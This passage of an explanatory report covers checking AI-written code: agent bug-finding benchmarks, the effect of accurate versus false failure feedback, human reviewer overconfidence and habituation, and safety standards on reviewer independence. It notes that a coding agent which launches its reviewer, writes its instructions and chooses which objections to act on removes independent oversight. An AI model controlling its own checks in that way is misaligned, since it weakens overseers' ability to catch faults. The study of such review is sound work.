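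*PROBE* (2026) tested agents on a harder task, finding bugs in a whole project without a recent change to focus on. The best of ten models found 20.8 percent of the bugs that maintainers later fixed. Most of the agents' findings matched none of those bugs, which is a very high false-alarm rate by that measure, but a panel of AI judges concluded that most of the findings were real bugs of a different kind. Agents tended to report local mistakes such as wrong arithmetic or comparisons, while maintainers more often fixed incomplete handling of inputs and errors in the parts of a program that other people use. Because the judges were also AI models, their agreement is weaker evidence than a maintainer's fix.

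Accurate failure reports help even when they contain little detail. Cuadron and Gupta tested agents on chains of requests, in which each request builds on the last. Agents completed 51 percent of the chains without feedback. They completed 59 percent when they received the message "verification failed" after each failed request and could try one repair. For two models, naming the failing tests once helped as much as about three rounds of the bare message.

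Those messages were accurate because they came from hidden tests. The researchers also deliberately sent false messages rejecting correct submissions. Rejecting one correct submission in ten lowered completion by at most two points, but rejecting half of them eliminated most of the gain. The strict GPT reviewers rejected correct code about half the time, and they would also have missed many of the faults.

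### Human reviewers

People have knowledge that no model has, such as what the carrier charges, but they miss many faults. The students who read railway signalling code in the experiment described earlier missed 44 percent of the planted faults in one program. The programmers in Kaufman and Murali's study did no better than chance when judging wrong assertions, and were as confident about those as about correct ones.

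Spinellis (2026) argues in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* that AI-written code makes such mistakes more likely. A programmer who changes an unfamiliar system by hand has to understand it first, because otherwise the change will probably fail. A reviewer of an AI-written change that already passes its tests faces no such check, and may approve the change, wrongly believing they understand it. Psychologists call a related effect the illusion of explanatory depth. In the original experiments, students overestimated how well they could explain devices such as a sewing machine or a can opener.

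Spinellis adds that a human author's mistake often comes from a particular slip or confusion, which a reviewer who thinks differently can notice. Language models produce likely text, so even their faulty code tends to look plausible. People also tend to trust automated systems too much and check less themselves. The argument relies on studies of other tasks, not measurements of code review, but it fits the high confidence of Kaufman and Murali's participants. It applies to tests at least as well as to code, since a line that expects $9 at 20 kg looks normal and the test passes.

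Reviewers could restore some of the missing check by working out a few expected results from the specification before looking at the tests, as suggested earlier for TiCoder's users.

Reviewers may also become less careful with practice. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of pull requests by AI agents. Between their earliest and latest reviews, the approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and the number of comments on specific lines fell by 22 percent. Approval of human-written pull requests fell in the same projects over the same period, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general. The typical size of the agents' changes stayed the same, but size is a crude measure of difficulty, and experienced reviewers may have learned which changes were safe to approve. Higher approval would be a problem only if more faults got through, which can't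 be determined from approval rates alone.

Giving the human reviewer an AI review to start from does not obviously help. Yang and colleagues describe a controlled study in which expert developers received AI-written reviews. The experts found more minor issues but no more serious ones, and they neither saved time nor felt more confident. The reviews also drew their attention to the places the AI had commented on. If the AI and the author have both overlooked the price at 20 kg, a reviewer who starts from the AI's comments may overlook it too. Reading the specification and the tests before the AI's comments would be safer. The study predates the newest models, which find many more serious bugs.

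### What the engineering standards require

Some practitioners in *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (2025) worried that errors made in writing code might go undetected if AI also reviewed it. Engineers of safety-critical software have long had the same worry about people reviewing their own code, and the field's standards define what a separate check requires.

IEEE 1012, a general standard for verifying systems and software, distinguishes technical, managerial and financial independence. Technical independence means the verifiers took no part in development and form their own understanding of the problem. Managerial independence means a separate organisation decides what to check, how and when, and is free to report what it finds. Financial independence means the developers have no control over the verifiers' budget.

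A model in a fresh context partly meets IEEE 1012's requirement for technical independence. It has not seen the development conversation, and it can form its own understanding if it receives the specification without the code. But under the standard, verifiers should also use their own tools where practical, and should test any tools they share with developers for errors that could hide faults in the product. A model that both writes and reviews code is a shared tool, and the GPT models' leniency towards their own wrong code could be an example of such an error. A model from another company comes closer to technical independence, but it is not fully independent because the two models' errors overlap.

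The other two kinds of independence depend on who controls the reviewer, so choosing a different model can't provide them. Often the coding agent starts the reviewing agent, writes its instructions and decides which objections to act on. The reviewer then has no managerial independence, whichever company made its model. An organisation can provide some managerial independence by letting a separate team write the reviewer's instructions, choose what it examines and block a release.

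A development team that pays for its own reviews can save money by choosing a cheaper setting or stopping at the first approval, but it may miss bugs as a result. On CRBugBench, raising the reasoning effort of the small model GPT-5.6-luna increased the share of bugs it found from 36 to 57 percent, at 23 times the cost.

Aviation authorities accept DO-178C, a 2011 standard, as a way to show that aircraft software is safe. Some of its objectives require independence, which for verification means that someone other than the developer of an item checks it. The standard requires more independence where a failure would do more harm. Independence is required for 30 of the 71 objectives at Level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, and for only 2 of 26 at Level D, where the effects would be minor.

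One of its rules is that, where independence applies, the person who writes tests from the low-level requirements should not be the person who wrote the source code from them. Suppose one engineer asks a model for the code and another asks the same model for the tests. Using two engineers would satisfy the wording of the rule, but the code and the tests could still contain the same misreading of the requirements. The standard was written before language models could write code, so there was no reason for it to cover this case.

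DO-178C also allows a tool to do a human verifier's work. If nobody checks the tool's output, the developers generally have to qualify the tool, which means showing that it works reliably. An AI reviewer that accepts 77 percent of wrong code would have trouble qualifying. A test runner or a proof checker is a much better candidate, because its behaviour is easier to specify and test.

NASA's independent verification and validation programme has all three kinds of independence. NASA founded it in 1993, after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger led to calls for independent checks on the agency's software. Its analysts work in Fairmont, West Virginia, apart from the teams that develop the software. The agency's safety organisation oversees and funds them, so the managers of a mission that is late or over budget can't cut them to save money.

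The analysts ask whether the software will do what it should, whether it will avoid doing what it should not, and how it will respond under adverse conditions. Requirements often cover the first question in much more detail than the other two, so the analysts have to think of cases the developers may have left out. For the parcel program, one such case is a scale that reports no weight at all, which none of the three test suites covers.
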